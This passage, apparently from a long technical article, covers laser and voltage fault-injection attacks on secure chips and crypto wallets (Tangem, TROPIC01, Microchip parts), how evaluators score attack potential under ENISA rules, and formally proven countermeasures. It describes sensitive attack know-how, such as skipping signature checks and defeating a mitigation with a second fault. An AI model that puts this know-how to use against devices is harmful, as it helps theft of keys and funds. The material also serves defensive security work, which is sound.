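If a fault skips line 3, the program continues to line 4 and overwrites "invalid" with "valid". Ledger Donjon gives this as one possible explanation, since it does not know what the successful pulse did inside the chip. The long number in line 4 makes it unlikely that a few flipped bits would turn "invalid" into "valid", but it does not protect against a fault that leads the program to the instructions that write the number.

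Tropic Square's programmers knew about this kind of attack. The code that creates signatures compares the result twice, with a comment that the repetition is there to prevent fault injection, but the code that checks firmware signatures compares only once.

One accepted signature is enough to load a complete set of firmware. The update arrives in pieces, each of which contains the hash of the next, and the signature covers the hash of the first. As long as the signature can't be forged, the chip will detect a change to any piece. Attackers who bypass the signature check can calculate the hashes for their own firmware, and every piece then passes the chip's normal hash check.

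The chip checks the signature again each time it starts, so the team needed a second fault to make it run the modified firmware they had loaded. The same kind of pulse worked. The team needed about an hour on average to achieve both faults, without adjusting the timing for each run. The modified firmware then answered a request for the chip's identity with "HACK", which confirmed that the attack had succeeded.

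The team first located the vulnerable circuits using samples from Tropic Square that let it turn off the laser detectors. Some of the same positions still worked on a fresh sample with the detectors on, and the team could inject faults there without setting off an alarm. Such samples make an attack much easier to develop, even if the final target has all its defences active.

The project started on 23 December 2025 and first succeeded on 26 January 2026. The published code helped the team choose its target quickly. This is a drawback of open designs, although the Tangem attack succeeded against a secret chip and secret firmware. Customers can also check an open design to see whether a critical comparison occurs once or twice, which Tangem's customers could not do.

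#### Access to the stored secrets

Running unsigned firmware did not immediately reveal the stored secrets. A separate hardware block, called MAC-and-Destroy, releases a secret only when given the correct 32-byte input and limits the number of wrong attempts. Its keys come partly from permanently programmed fuses and partly from physical variations between chips. The main processor cannot read these keys, and a hardware barrier prevents it from accessing the memory that holds the secrets. Even malicious firmware should therefore have to use MAC-and-Destroy to obtain a secret.

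Ledger Donjon spent a month trying to break through this barrier, mainly with laser faults against the memory's access control, and failed. After the team reported the signature attack, Tropic Square examined the barrier itself and found a way for malicious firmware to reach the secrets. It announced the weakness but withheld the details until a new version of the chip could replace the old one. Ledger Donjon then resumed its work and found a combination of vulnerabilities that defeated MAC-and-Destroy completely. To its knowledge, an attacker can use them only after running arbitrary firmware.

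A month of unsuccessful testing proves little about whether a barrier is secure. In this case, a capable team failed to break the barrier while it was already vulnerable, then succeeded after learning that it could be broken. The same caution applies to certification tests, although the laboratories that run them have better access to design information.

When Ledger Donjon published its account in June 2026, neither company had released the details of how the attack reaches the secrets. The attack may depend on further faults or on a design mistake that a proof could have exposed.

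#### A mitigation that required one more fault

Tropic Square proposed to protect existing chips by disabling maintenance mode, the state in which they accept updates. It sent Ledger Donjon five samples configured this way, along with a firmware update signed with the wrong key. The update would reveal a secret if the team managed to install and run it.

The team, which had previously made the chip accept an invalid signature, now used a fault to make it reject the valid signature on its own firmware at start-up. The chip then fell back to maintenance mode despite the setting, and the original attack worked from there. The fault led to a state with weaker protection, even though making a security check too strict looks harmless in isolation.

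With the mitigation, loading the firmware took two faults instead of one. As with the RSA check, the benefit depends on how difficult the additional fault is. Here it worked close to 90% of the time, so the mitigation reduced the attack's success rate per attempt by only about a tenth. The new fault also occurred early in start-up, which allowed many attempts per second. Ledger Donjon reports that the attack became slower but still took less than an hour.

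According to Ledger Donjon, Tropic Square acknowledged the problem promptly, asked detailed questions and supported publication. The sample and challenge that Tropic Square supplied are better evidence of its attitude, because they let an outside team show that the proposed repair was not enough.

### Microchip's authentication chips

Earlier attacks on chips from the American manufacturer Microchip also targeted single decisions. Dike-Ndulue describes the ATECC508A, which the Coldcard Mk2 wallet uses to store its seed, the number from which the wallet derives all its keys. The chip keeps the seed in a memory slot that can be read only after the chip receives a value calculated from the correct PIN. In 2020, Ledger Donjon fired a laser at the chip as it checked this condition, and the chip released the seed without the PIN.

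The equipment cost about $200,000, similar to the figure for the Tangem attack. The team had to remove the chip from the wallet and mill away part of its package, and it destroyed many chips while searching for a working fault. Ledger Donjon also attacked the successor chip, the ATECC608A, which required two faults instead of one. As with TROPIC01, the extra fault made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

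Neither the ATECC508A nor Microchip's ATAES132A had a Common Criteria certificate. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC in Germany extracted a secret key from the ATAES132A. According to Dike-Ndulue, the researchers had no source code, design documents or photographs of the circuits. Transistors emit faint light when they switch, so the researchers photographed this light while the chip ran different commands to see which parts were active. They then aimed a laser at the likely location of the access check and read the protected key without its password.

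The data sheet of the ATAES132A lists detectors for abnormal voltage, temperature, frequency and light, an active metal shield, and encrypted memory. Manufacturers advertise much the same defences for certified chips, so such a list is weak evidence of how well a chip resists faults. Neither of these two chips had passed the tests for a high-level certificate, so they cannot be used to estimate how often those tests miss such an attack.

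### Attacks on formally modelled functions

None of these accounts demonstrates a fault attack on a function that the developer had modelled formally at EAL6 or EAL7. The Tangem attack comes closest, because the reaction of the security detectors is among the four parts of the Samsung chip that ANSSI rated EAL6. If the suspected counter of laser pulses belongs to this reaction, Ledger Donjon interrupted a modelled function whenever it cut the power. But the counter could equally belong to Tangem's firmware, and the formal model may omit it. Even if the model included the counter, the proof could still be correct. For example, it could show that every alarm leads to an attempt to raise the count, while assuming that the power lasts long enough for the write to finish.

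The modelled functions may be hard to attack. They tend to be small and central, and chip designers can protect a few such mechanisms more thoroughly than a customer can protect every check in its own firmware. The Samsung chip's memories also resisted the laser in the Tangem experiments, although Ledger Donjon was not trying to defeat the formally modelled access control.

Confidentiality is another possible explanation. For the Samsung chip, CEA-Leti gave its full technical report to ANSSI, while the public received a 15-page certification report and a version of the security target prepared for publication. French rules let the company that commissions an evaluation decide whether the certification report is made public. If a laboratory breaks a modelled function during an evaluation, the developer can fix the product before certification or abandon the application for certification, and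 outsiders may never learn about the attack.

Independent teams can test products they buy despite confidentiality, but they have little reason to choose a modelled function. Ledger Donjon wanted access to the money, and a password check in the firmware offered a shorter route than the lock on the chip's test mode. The cases are therefore only weak evidence that the modelled functions are strong. Certified chips have also failed without fault injection. The ROCA flaw (2017) let attackers calculate some private RSA keys from public ones, and the EUCLEAK flaw (2024) exposed signing keys through electromagnetic emissions.

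### Proof, assumption or scope

When an attacker defeats a formally verified product, the proof may be wrong, for instance because the tool that checked it had an error. The proof may be right but depend on an assumption that was false during the attack. Or the attacker may have used a part of the product that the certificate did not cover. More than one of these can apply to the same attack.

In the Tangem case, the chip did not execute the password check as written, contrary to the assumption that it would. The check was also outside the certified target, so even a perfect evaluation of the chip could not have covered it. Evaluating the complete card would have corrected the scope, but protecting the check against the fault would have required redundant checks in the firmware or a chip that detected the pulse in time.

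The question of scope does not apply to the chips without a known certificate. Their designers still relied on the chip to execute a security check correctly, and a formal proof of the same code would have required the same assumption. The table also includes the Java Card on which Vetillard and Ferrari bypassed the firewall.

| Case | Common Criteria certificate | Failure of a proof | Failure of an assumption | Failure of scope |
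|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangem card | Chip at EAL6+, no evaluation of the firmware reported | None shown | Yes, the chip did not execute the password check correctly | Yes, the certificate excluded Tangem's firmware |
| TROPIC01, signature check | None reported | No proof reported | Yes, the chip accepted an invalid signature and later rejected a valid one | Does not arise |
| TROPIC01, stored secrets | None reported | No proof reported | Unclear while the details are unpublished | Does not arise |
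| ATECC508A | None | No proof reported | Yes, the chip released the seed without the PIN | Does not arise |
| ATAES132A | None | No proof reported | Yes, the chip released the key without the password | Does not arise |
| Java Card tested by Vetillard and Ferrari | Many certificates, schemes not named | No proof reported | Yes, the card misread an instruction and the firewall allowed a forbidden access | Unclear |

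## How evaluators score resistance to attack

Someone with enough time, money and spare cards could probably break almost any chip, so certification cannot guarantee that no attack exists. Smart card evaluators estimate how much effort each attack would take and convert the estimate into points. A product passes at AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack they find scores at least 31.

The European scoring rules come from the ENISA guide that also defines the equipment classes. Version 2 is dated February 2025, and ENISA first published it as a draft without legal force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) then made it binding for certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025, including reassessments of older products. Certifications already under way may still use the earlier version. ENISA's web page for the method, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024),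 now lists version 2 as the applicable one.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Under the general Common Criteria method, evaluators rate an attack as a whole. For smart cards, they rate two phases separately, because demonstrating an attack for the first time can take far more effort than repeating it from instructions.

Identification means finding an attack and showing that it works against the product, including building any special equipment. It ends with a script, a step-by-step description that records, for example, where and when to fire a laser pulse. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another unit. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this with the complete script. ENISA describes this assumption as the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they learn.

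Evaluators don't have to carry out every step of an attack. If an experiment reveals part of a key, they can work out how an attacker would obtain the rest. They often estimate the exploitation phase without performing it, then add the points for the two phases.

### The points

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
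| | Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| | More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| | More than four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: anyone can get it | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted: shared under confidentiality agreements | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive: limited to particular teams | 4 | 3 |
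| | Critical: limited to teams that strictly need it | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+: known to a few individuals | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
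| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the tools as their manuals describe, while an expert can also invent attacks or adapt them to a new target. The "multiple experts" rating applies to attacks that need expertise in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and fault injection. Points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs.

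An attack may need many samples because it destroys chips or works on only some of them. If it needs more than a certain number, evaluators rate it "not practical", which counts as high resistance regardless of its other points. If a company makes 20,000 units, for example, the limit is 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. An attack that needs several similar specialized workstations gets one extra point for equipment. If the workstations are clearly different in kind, they count as bespoke equipment.

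Open samples are units on which evaluators can run their own test software and bypass some of the protection. The TROPIC01 samples that let Ledger Donjon turn off the laser detectors would probably count. In *CHES 2016 tutorial part 1*, Lomné gives the example of the two-fault attack on an RSA signature with a final check. Evaluators use open samples to find the right places and moments for the two laser pulses, then try the attack on a normal, closed card. A real attacker might not have open samples, so evaluators calculate the score twice, once for what they did, with points for the open samples, and once for the estimated effort without them. The lower score normally counts.

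The total determines which attackers the product can resist:

| Total for both phases | Resists attackers with | Highest AVA_VAN level met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic potential | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic potential | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential | 4 |
| 31 or more | High potential | 5 |

The lowest-scoring attack decides the result, so a card that resists laser attacks very well still fails if a voltage glitch made with inexpensive equipment reveals its key.

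### How much testing a laboratory does

According to ENISA, testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, in addition to the analysis of its design. A composite product on a certified chip takes one to three person-months. Laboratories may deviate from these figures if they give the certification body a reason.

Evaluators have to divide their time among every kind of attack, including side-channel measurements and attacks on the software, while a criminal group could spend longer on a single fault. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how long an attack would take beyond the time they spent on it. They can award the points for an attack that takes more than four months only if measurements support the estimate.

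Evaluators also have to choose what to test. Brightsight's *Fault Injection, a fast moving target in evaluations*, a 2011 talk by an evaluation laboratory, lists fault attacks that hackers had carried out. The attacks targeted phone cards, pay-TV cards and microcontrollers, and one unblocked more than 300,000 chips on a production line. All of them used voltage glitches and needed only basic attack potential. Brightsight warned that increasingly complicated laser tests could distract laboratories from simpler and more threatening attacks. The list is old, but the warning still makes sense when testing time is fixed.

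### Scoring the Tangem attack

The table below illustrates the method by scoring the laser attack on the Tangem card's password check. The score is not an official rating. Ledger Donjon did not publish how long the initial work took or how many cards it used up, so the score is based on assumed values of more than a month and fewer than ten cards.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
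|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | About two hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient or expert | 2–4 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | One card | 0 |
| Equipment | Several specialized tools | 4 | One or several specialized tools | 4–5 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | – | – |
| Total | | 14 | | 9–12 |

The sum is 23 to 26, well short of 31. The score for exploitation is a range because it is unclear whether someone with the script could simply follow it or would need an expert's skill to prepare the card and operate the laser. It is also unclear whether they would need the equipment that Ledger Donjon used to find the right moment.

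Changing one assumption at a time moves the total as follows:

| Changed assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| The initial work took between a week and a month | 21–24 |
| It took more than four months | 24–27 |
| It used up 10 to 29 cards | 24–27 |
| It used up 30 to 99 cards | 25–28 |
| It used up more than 100 cards | 26–29 |
| Finding the attack required multiple experts | 25–28 |
| The equipment counts as bespoke in both phases | 26–28 |

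None of these changes alone brings the total to 31. That would take a combination, such as multiple experts, more than 100 cards and the highest figure for exploitation. It seems unlikely that the attack would need that many cards, because a card lasted more than a day after the team learned to cut the power in time. If Tangem had submitted the complete card for an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation, this attack would therefore very probably have made it fail. The score applies to the card with Tangem's firmware, not to the Samsung chip alone.

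The choice between AVA_VAN.3 and AVA_VAN.4 is much less certain, because the threshold of 25 points falls in the middle of the original range. A developer who persuaded the laboratory that the attack needed multiple experts would gain two points, which could move the card up a level. Even at 23 points, the card could in principle earn the European grade "high", which starts at AVA_VAN.3, as long as no other attack scored below 21.

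Tangem called the attack's risk to everyday users "virtually non-existent", according to The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026). In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, published on Tangem's website, Nilov stresses that an attacker needs the card itself, invasive preparation, laser equipment and expertise. The score already includes points for equipment and expertise, and the scoring method assumes that an attacker can obtain cards. These obstacles account for most of the 23 to 26 points but do not raise the total to 31.

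Tangem could still be right about the risk to a typical owner. That risk depends on how likely a thief is to get the card and how much money the card controls. Neither affects the score, so a prepaid card worth €20 needs the same 31 points as a wallet worth €2 million.

### Attacks with the same total

Adding the two phases together can hide how cheap an attack becomes after someone has found it. The following two hypothetical attacks both score exactly 31:

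| | Easy to repeat | Hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | More than a month, multiple experts, critical information, 30 to 99 samples and multiple bespoke tools (27 points) | More than a month, one expert, public information, 30 to 99 samples and specialized equipment (15 points) |
| Exploitation | Less than an hour, a proficient attacker and standard equipment (4 points) | More than a month, an expert and specialized equipment (16 points) |

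A product vulnerable to either attack still passes at AVA_VAN.5. But a thief with 100 stolen cards could open all of them in under 100 hours with the attack that is easy to repeat, while the other attack would take one team more than eight years.

If the initial attack reveals a master key common to all cards, ENISA generally awards no points for exploitation. The product can still pass if identification alone scores 31, even though one successful attack would then compromise every card.

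The method does count quick repetition against a product. Work lasting more than a month earns eight points in exploitation but only five in identification, so an attack that is quick to repeat must be much harder to find to earn the same total. Publishing the two subtotals would let buyers judge the difference, but the European Commission requires public certification reports to include the AVA_VAN level, not the scores.

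### How scores age

A score can fall without any change to the product. Suppose an attack with an electromagnetic workstation scores 33, and the workstations later become cheap enough to move from the specialized to the standard class. The attack loses two points in each phase and now scores 29, so the product no longer meets AVA_VAN.5. Published research can also lower a score by letting a proficient attacker do what once required an expert. ENISA also stops counting the effort of inventing a new technique after a date set by the certification body.

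The points have changed little. The table in Brightsight's 2011 talk has the same values for expertise and equipment as version 2. Version 2 adds a level for 10 to 29 samples and raises the points for the most closely guarded open samples from six to nine. ENISA can keep the method current mainly by moving tools between classes and adding new attacks to its catalogue.

Certificates are normally valid for no more than five years, so products eventually need a new assessment. The holder can request a reassessment earlier, and the certification body can also start a review if it has good reason. In a reassessment, the laboratory repeats the parts of the vulnerability analysis that new threats may have affected. Under the 2025 amendment, the certification body confirms or extends the certificate if the product passes. If the product fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new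 one with a different scope.

These measures work only if someone uses them, and a fall in the price of a workstation does not automatically trigger a reassessment. Many products also outlast their certificates; a passport is often valid for ten years. The laboratory that did the original evaluation normally does the reassessment too, which saves work but makes it more likely that anything it overlooked the first time will be missed again.

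### Who pays the laboratory, and who checks it

The developer pays for the evaluation and usually wants the certificate quickly. In 2011, Brightsight described the developer as the sponsor of the process, mainly interested in the certificate and often under pressure from its own customer, and the laboratory as "always too expensive and too slow". Brightsight said it was describing ordinary business and accusing nobody, and thought developers did very good work nine times out of ten. It presented no evidence that laboratories had inflated scores, but a laboratory that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient when a point is in doubt.

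The main safeguard is the certification body, which Brightsight described as having no commercial interest in the result. The laboratory must justify each value in its report, and the developer may challenge the values before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. For the grade "high", the European Commission adds further oversight:

- National authorities must authorize both the laboratory and the certification body, after interviews and a review of at least one pilot project.
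- Experts from certification bodies in other member states assess each certification body at least every five years. For smart cards, they also assess its laboratories.
- National authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year, across both grades.

These checks should discourage a laboratory from giving a known attack too many points. They are less likely to reveal an attack that nobody tried, because reviewers mostly examine the laboratory's evidence and do not repeat its tests. To reduce this risk, laboratories have to consider every attack in a catalogue that chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiled together.

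The public version of the catalogue contains only outlines. Certification bodies keep the detailed descriptions and can supply examples of past ratings, which helps different laboratories score the same attack consistently. Outsiders cannot see these examples or the full evaluation reports, so they can't tell whether a product passed with 31 points or 45. The secrecy is justified because a detailed report on a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. It also means that laboratories can be ahead of public research. According to *CHES 2016 tutorial part 1*, laboratories routinely used lasers triggered by patterns in a chip's power consumption when academic researchers hardly knew of such tools.

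The 2025 amendment requires ENISA to publish the security target with each certificate. Buyers can then compare the claims and assumptions of different products, but they still have to trust the laboratory and the certification body on the scores.

### When a certified product turns out to be vulnerable

Under the European scheme, a company that learns of a possible vulnerability in its certified product must record it and analyse its impact. Where applicable, the company calculates a score with the same method as the original evaluation. If other certified products build on the vulnerable one, as when many card makers rely on the same chip, the company must also warn the holders of those products' certificates. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025) explains how companies, laboratories and authorities should apply these rules.

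If the vulnerability probably means that the product no longer meets its certificate, the company must report it to the certification body or the national authority. What happens next depends on whether the vulnerability is residual, that is, beyond the attackers the evaluation assumed:

| Result of the analysis | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Residual | The certificate remains, and the company monitors the vulnerability |
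| Not residual, but fixable | The company proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| Not residual and not fixable | The certification body withdraws the certificate |

Ledger Donjon mentions no certificate for the Tangem card's firmware, and ANSSI certified the Samsung chip in 2024, a year before the European scheme took effect. If the complete card did have a European certificate at AVA_VAN.5, an attack scoring 23 to 26 would not be residual, and the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate because cards already in circulation cannot receive new firmware. At AVA_VAN.3, the same attack would be residual and the certificate would remain.

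If a product can receive updates, its certificate may also cover a process for issuing patches. The company can then distribute a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it, but must submit the patch within five working days. Without such a process, customers might have to choose between a vulnerable certified version and a patched but uncertified one.

While a review is pending, the certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days. The national authority can extend this to a year in total. The company has to tell its customers about the suspension and publish the reasons, except for details that would create a security risk.

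The weakest part of the procedure is that the company carries out the first analysis itself. If it gives an attack 31 points and concludes that the certificate is unaffected, it does not have to report the attack. The certification body can request the information, but only if it knows about the attack. It can easily find out when an outside team publishes one, as Ledger Donjon did. It may never learn of an attack that only the company knows about if the company gives it too many points.

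After a withdrawal, the company may no longer advertise the product as certified. It must also enter any vulnerability that is "publicly known and remediated" in the European vulnerability database or a similar public register. Read literally, this requirement does not cover vulnerabilities that cannot be fixed, although people still carrying the affected cards would need the warning most.

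## Countermeasures and proofs that include faults

Comparing the PIN twice is redundant in the original proof about the PIN check. A proof can show how the second comparison helps only if the developer adds both the attacker's faults and the defences against them to the model.

### What each defence stops and misses

Chip designers and programmers combine several defences, because each one stops only some faults:

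| Defence | How it works | A fault it stops | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Circuits react to abnormal voltage, light or temperature | A voltage glitch that crosses the sensor's threshold | A laser pulse that lands between the light detectors |
| Error-detecting memory | Extra bits stored with each value reveal a change | One changed bit in a stored key | A value that changes after the processor has read it |
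| Duplicated logic | Two circuits do the same work and a third compares them | A wrong result in one circuit | A wrong input that reaches both circuits |
| Repeated checks | The program makes the same test again | One skipped test | A fault that skips both tests |
| Widely separated codes | "True" and "false" differ in many bits | A few flipped bits | A jump to the instruction that writes "true" |
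| Control-flow checks | The program confirms that it arrived by a permitted route | A jump from one part of the program into another | A wrong number in a calculation |
| Random timing | The chip inserts pauses of random length | A pulse fired after a fixed delay | A pulse triggered by the chip's power consumption |
| Fault counter | The chip erases its keys or shuts down after a set number of alarms | A long series of detected attempts | A fault that sets off no alarm |

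Kassem and Falcone (2019), in *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification*, consider hardware defences expensive and impractical for off-the-shelf products, which leaves programmers to rely on software. Many programs treat zero as false and every other number as true, so one flipped bit can turn false into true. The PIN program they studied instead stores "true" as 10101010 and "false" as 01010101, so a fault would have to flip all eight bits to turn one into the other.

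*ARMORY* (Hoffmann, Schellenberg and Paar, 2021) describes a control-flow check that divides a program into blocks, which the processor should enter only at the beginning and leave only at the end. Each block has a number, and a register holds the current block's number. Suppose block A, numbered 1010, leads to block B, numbered 0110. On entry, B flips the first two bits of the register. If the program came from A, the register now contains 0110, which is B's number. If a fault made it jump there from a block numbered 0011, the register contains 1111 and the program raises an alarm. The method cannot detect a jump within a block, because such a jump doesn't involve this comparison.

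### Hardening the PIN check

The simplest way to protect the comparison is to repeat it:

```
1  if tries_left == 0: stop
2  tries_left = tries_left - 1
3  if entered_pin != stored_pin: stop
4  if entered_pin != stored_pin: raise alarm and stop
5  tries_left = 3
6  unlock()
```

If an attacker enters a wrong PIN and skips line 3, line 4 raises an alarm. Skipping only line 4 doesn't help, because the program has already stopped at line 3. The attacker now has to skip both lines or jump past them.

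The compiled program must keep both tests, and each test should load the two PINs from memory separately. If the program loads the stored PIN into a register once and uses it for both tests, a single corrupted load can make both give the wrong answer.

The counter needs its own protection, because skipping line 1 or line 2 still gives a thief extra guesses. A programmer can simply repeat line 1, but repeating line 2 would deduct two tries in every normal run. A temporary copy solves this problem:

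```
2a  copy = tries_left
2b  copy = tries_left
2c  tries_left = copy - 1
2d  tries_left = copy - 1
```

These four lines deduct exactly one try, whether the processor executes all of them or skips any one.

### The theorem with faults

Let F be a fault model and k the largest number of faults that the attacker can cause in one run. The stronger theorem is:

*On every trace with at most k faults from F, the policy holds or the chip raises an alarm.*

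A trace may now contain faulty steps as well as correct ones. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues, 2023) calls a program robust up to a certain number of faults if no attack with that many faults or fewer succeeds.

For the hardened PIN check, let F contain only skipped lines and let k be 1. The policy is again that the card unlocks only if the entered PIN, e, equals the stored PIN, p. The proof needs an invariant that counts the lines skipped so far, f:

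| Next line | What is always true there |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | The card is locked |
| 4 | The card is locked, and e = p or f ≥ 1 |
| 5 or 6 | The card is locked, and e = p or f ≥ 2 |
| end | e = p or f ≥ 2 |

The program can get from line 3 to line 4 without a fault only if e = p. Otherwise it must skip line 3, which raises f to at least 1. The same argument applies at line 4, so a program that reaches line 5 with a wrong PIN has skipped at least two lines. Since k is 1, this cannot happen, and the card unlocks only for the right PIN. With three copies of the test, the same proof would work for k = 2.

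A card that raised an alarm in every run would also satisfy the theorem. The developer therefore has to prove separately that the card accepts the right PIN and raises no alarm when no fault is injected. The alarm must also take effect before a secret leaves the chip. Otherwise, a card could reveal its key, then raise the alarm, and still satisfy the theorem.

### How the number of cases grows

Suppose a program executes 1,000 instructions and the only possible fault is an instruction skip. The number of ways to choose the skipped instructions is:

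| Skipped instructions | Cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 |

At 1,000 simulated runs per second, the single skips take one second and the triple skips almost two days. In a richer fault model, where the attacker can flip any bit of a 32-bit instruction, there are 32,000 cases with one fault and about 512 million with two. These counts are for one input, and a PIN check has 10,000 possible entries. A fault can also make the program run longer or take a new path, which adds more places where the next fault can occur.

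#### Exhaustive simulation

The most direct method is to simulate every case. ARMORY, a simulator by Hoffmann and colleagues, executes the machine code of programs for a common family of ARM processors and applies up to 24 kinds of fault at every possible point. It saves the simulated processor's state just before each fault so that it does not have to restart the program for every case, and it skips combinations of faults that contain a smaller attack already known to work. On 56 processor cores, ARMORY checked each version of a start-up program for all single faults in at most 22 seconds. Checking pairs of faults took between 8 and 24 hours, even without the fault models that target single bits.

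Simulation covers every fault in the chosen model, but only for the inputs the researcher supplies. Proving a result for all 10,000 four-digit PINs requires either a different method or 10,000 times as many runs as for one PIN.

#### Symbolic execution

In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with symbols in place of specific inputs. At each branch, it records the condition the symbols must meet for the program to take that path, and a solver looks for values that satisfy these conditions. Boespflug and colleagues use a tool called Lazart that also represents faults as symbols, with a yes-or-no variable for every place where a fault might occur. The solver then searches for faults and inputs that together break the security property.

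They applied it to a function that compares two four-byte PINs in a loop. The function assumes at first that the PINs match and changes its answer when it finds a difference. The fault model allowed up to eight inverted tests, and all four bytes of the entered PIN were wrong. Lazart found the following numbers of successful attacks before and after the researchers repeated the tests:

| Faults in the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
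|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function with repeated tests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The single-fault attack on the original function ends the loop before it compares any bytes, so the answer remains "match". In the hardened function, the attacker must also defeat a check that the loop ran to its end. Every attack is still possible but now needs twice as many faults.

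One of the added tests did not improve security, because no successful attack had to defeat it. Boespflug and colleagues used such results to place defences only where they block an attack, which required far fewer defences than protecting every test.

They also identified a fault that repeated tests cannot stop. A program often has one block for "yes" followed by another for "no", with a jump at the end of the first block that takes the processor past the second. If a fault skips this jump, both blocks run, even though the test gave the right answer. This resembles the suspected fault in TROPIC01's signature check. A control-flow check can detect a skipped jump, and Boespflug and colleagues proved this for a simple example using Frama-C, the toolset Thales used for its virtual machine.

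#### Model checking

A model checker explores the states that a system can reach. Many runs can lead to the same state, which the checker has to explore only once. For the unlocking policy of the hardened PIN check, it has to track only the next line of code, whether the PINs match, whether the card is unlocked or has raised an alarm, and the number of faults so far. It can therefore treat all 9,999 wrong PINs as one case.

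The number of states can still grow too quickly in larger programs, so researchers often check small pieces separately and prove that they remain safe when combined.

### A verified replacement for almost every instruction

In *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014) protected programs for 32-bit ARM processors this way. They designed replacements for almost all of the 151 instructions in the Thumb-2 instruction set, so that skipping any one instruction would not change the result. Many instructions, such as copying a number from one register to another, can simply run twice. An instruction that adds to a register and stores the sum there needs a temporary copy, as line 2 of the PIN check did.

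The researchers modelled each instruction and its replacement as two transition systems. To represent a skipped instruction, they added a faulty step that only moves to the next instruction, and they allowed at most one such step per replacement. A model checker then confirmed that both systems always finish with the same result. Because each replacement leaves the processor in the correct state for the next one, the proof extends to programs built from these replacements, even with more than one skip, as long as no two skips affect the same replacement.

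For most of the proofs, the researchers reduced the processor's 32-bit registers to 4 bits, which kept each proof under a second. With 16-bit registers, proving the most complicated replacement took 29 hours, and the model checker could not handle registers larger than 24 bits. They argue that 4 bits are enough to represent the relevant effects, and the results were the same for the smaller and larger models. This is good evidence that the results hold for the full-size processor, but extending them to it relies on an argument that the model checker did not verify.

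With this protection, one AES encryption program took 114% longer and needed three times as much memory for its code. Protecting only the last two rounds reduced the extra time to 19%, but the code grew to almost four times its original size. A few instructions have no general replacement, so the compiler must avoid them or the programmer must protect them in another way.

### Proofs about RSA countermeasures

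For RSA signatures, a proof has to cover wrong numbers as well as skipped instructions, since an error in one half of the calculation can reveal the key. The obvious check is to verify the signature before releasing it. *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014) notes that cards do not always store the public number e that this check needs. If e is large, the check also doubles the computing time. Cryptographers have therefore built checks into the calculation itself.

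Shamir proposed adding a small prime r to both halves. The card computes one half modulo p × r and the other modulo q × r. Both results must then have the same remainder when divided by r. In the earlier example, p was 11, q was 13 and the message was 5. With r = 7, the calculation looks like this:

| | First half, modulo 77 | Second half, modulo 91 | Remainders after division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
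| Correct run | 26 | 47 | 5 and 5 |
| Fault in the second half | 26 | 48 | 5 and 6 |

The card detects the fault because the remainders differ. A random error would escape detection about once in seven attempts, but real implementations use a much larger r. With a 32-bit prime, the chance is about one in four billion.

This check does not cover the later steps. After computing 47, the card reduces it modulo 13 to get 8, the number it needs for the signature. If a fault changes this 8 to 9, the card outputs the faulty signature 48, which reveals the factor 11. The check compares only 26 and 47, which are both correct, so it misses the fault. Aumüller and colleagues added tests of the later steps. One test checks that the finished signature and the second half, 47, leave the same remainder when divided by 13. Here 48 leaves 9 and 47 leaves 8, so the card detects the error.

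Gaps in countermeasures are easy to miss without proofs. Rauzy and Guilley report that attackers broke several countermeasures and that the designers then repaired them. For example, a method by Vigilant failed because a fault could corrupt simple calculations such as p − 1. Other researchers published a correction.

In 2013, Christofi, Chetali, Goubin and Vigilant had already used Frama-C to produce a formal proof for an RSA implementation. According to Rauzy and Guilley, the proof covered an abstract version of the program with reduced parameters and only one kind of fault, which sets an entire intermediate value to zero. It therefore does not cover faults that change a value to some other number.

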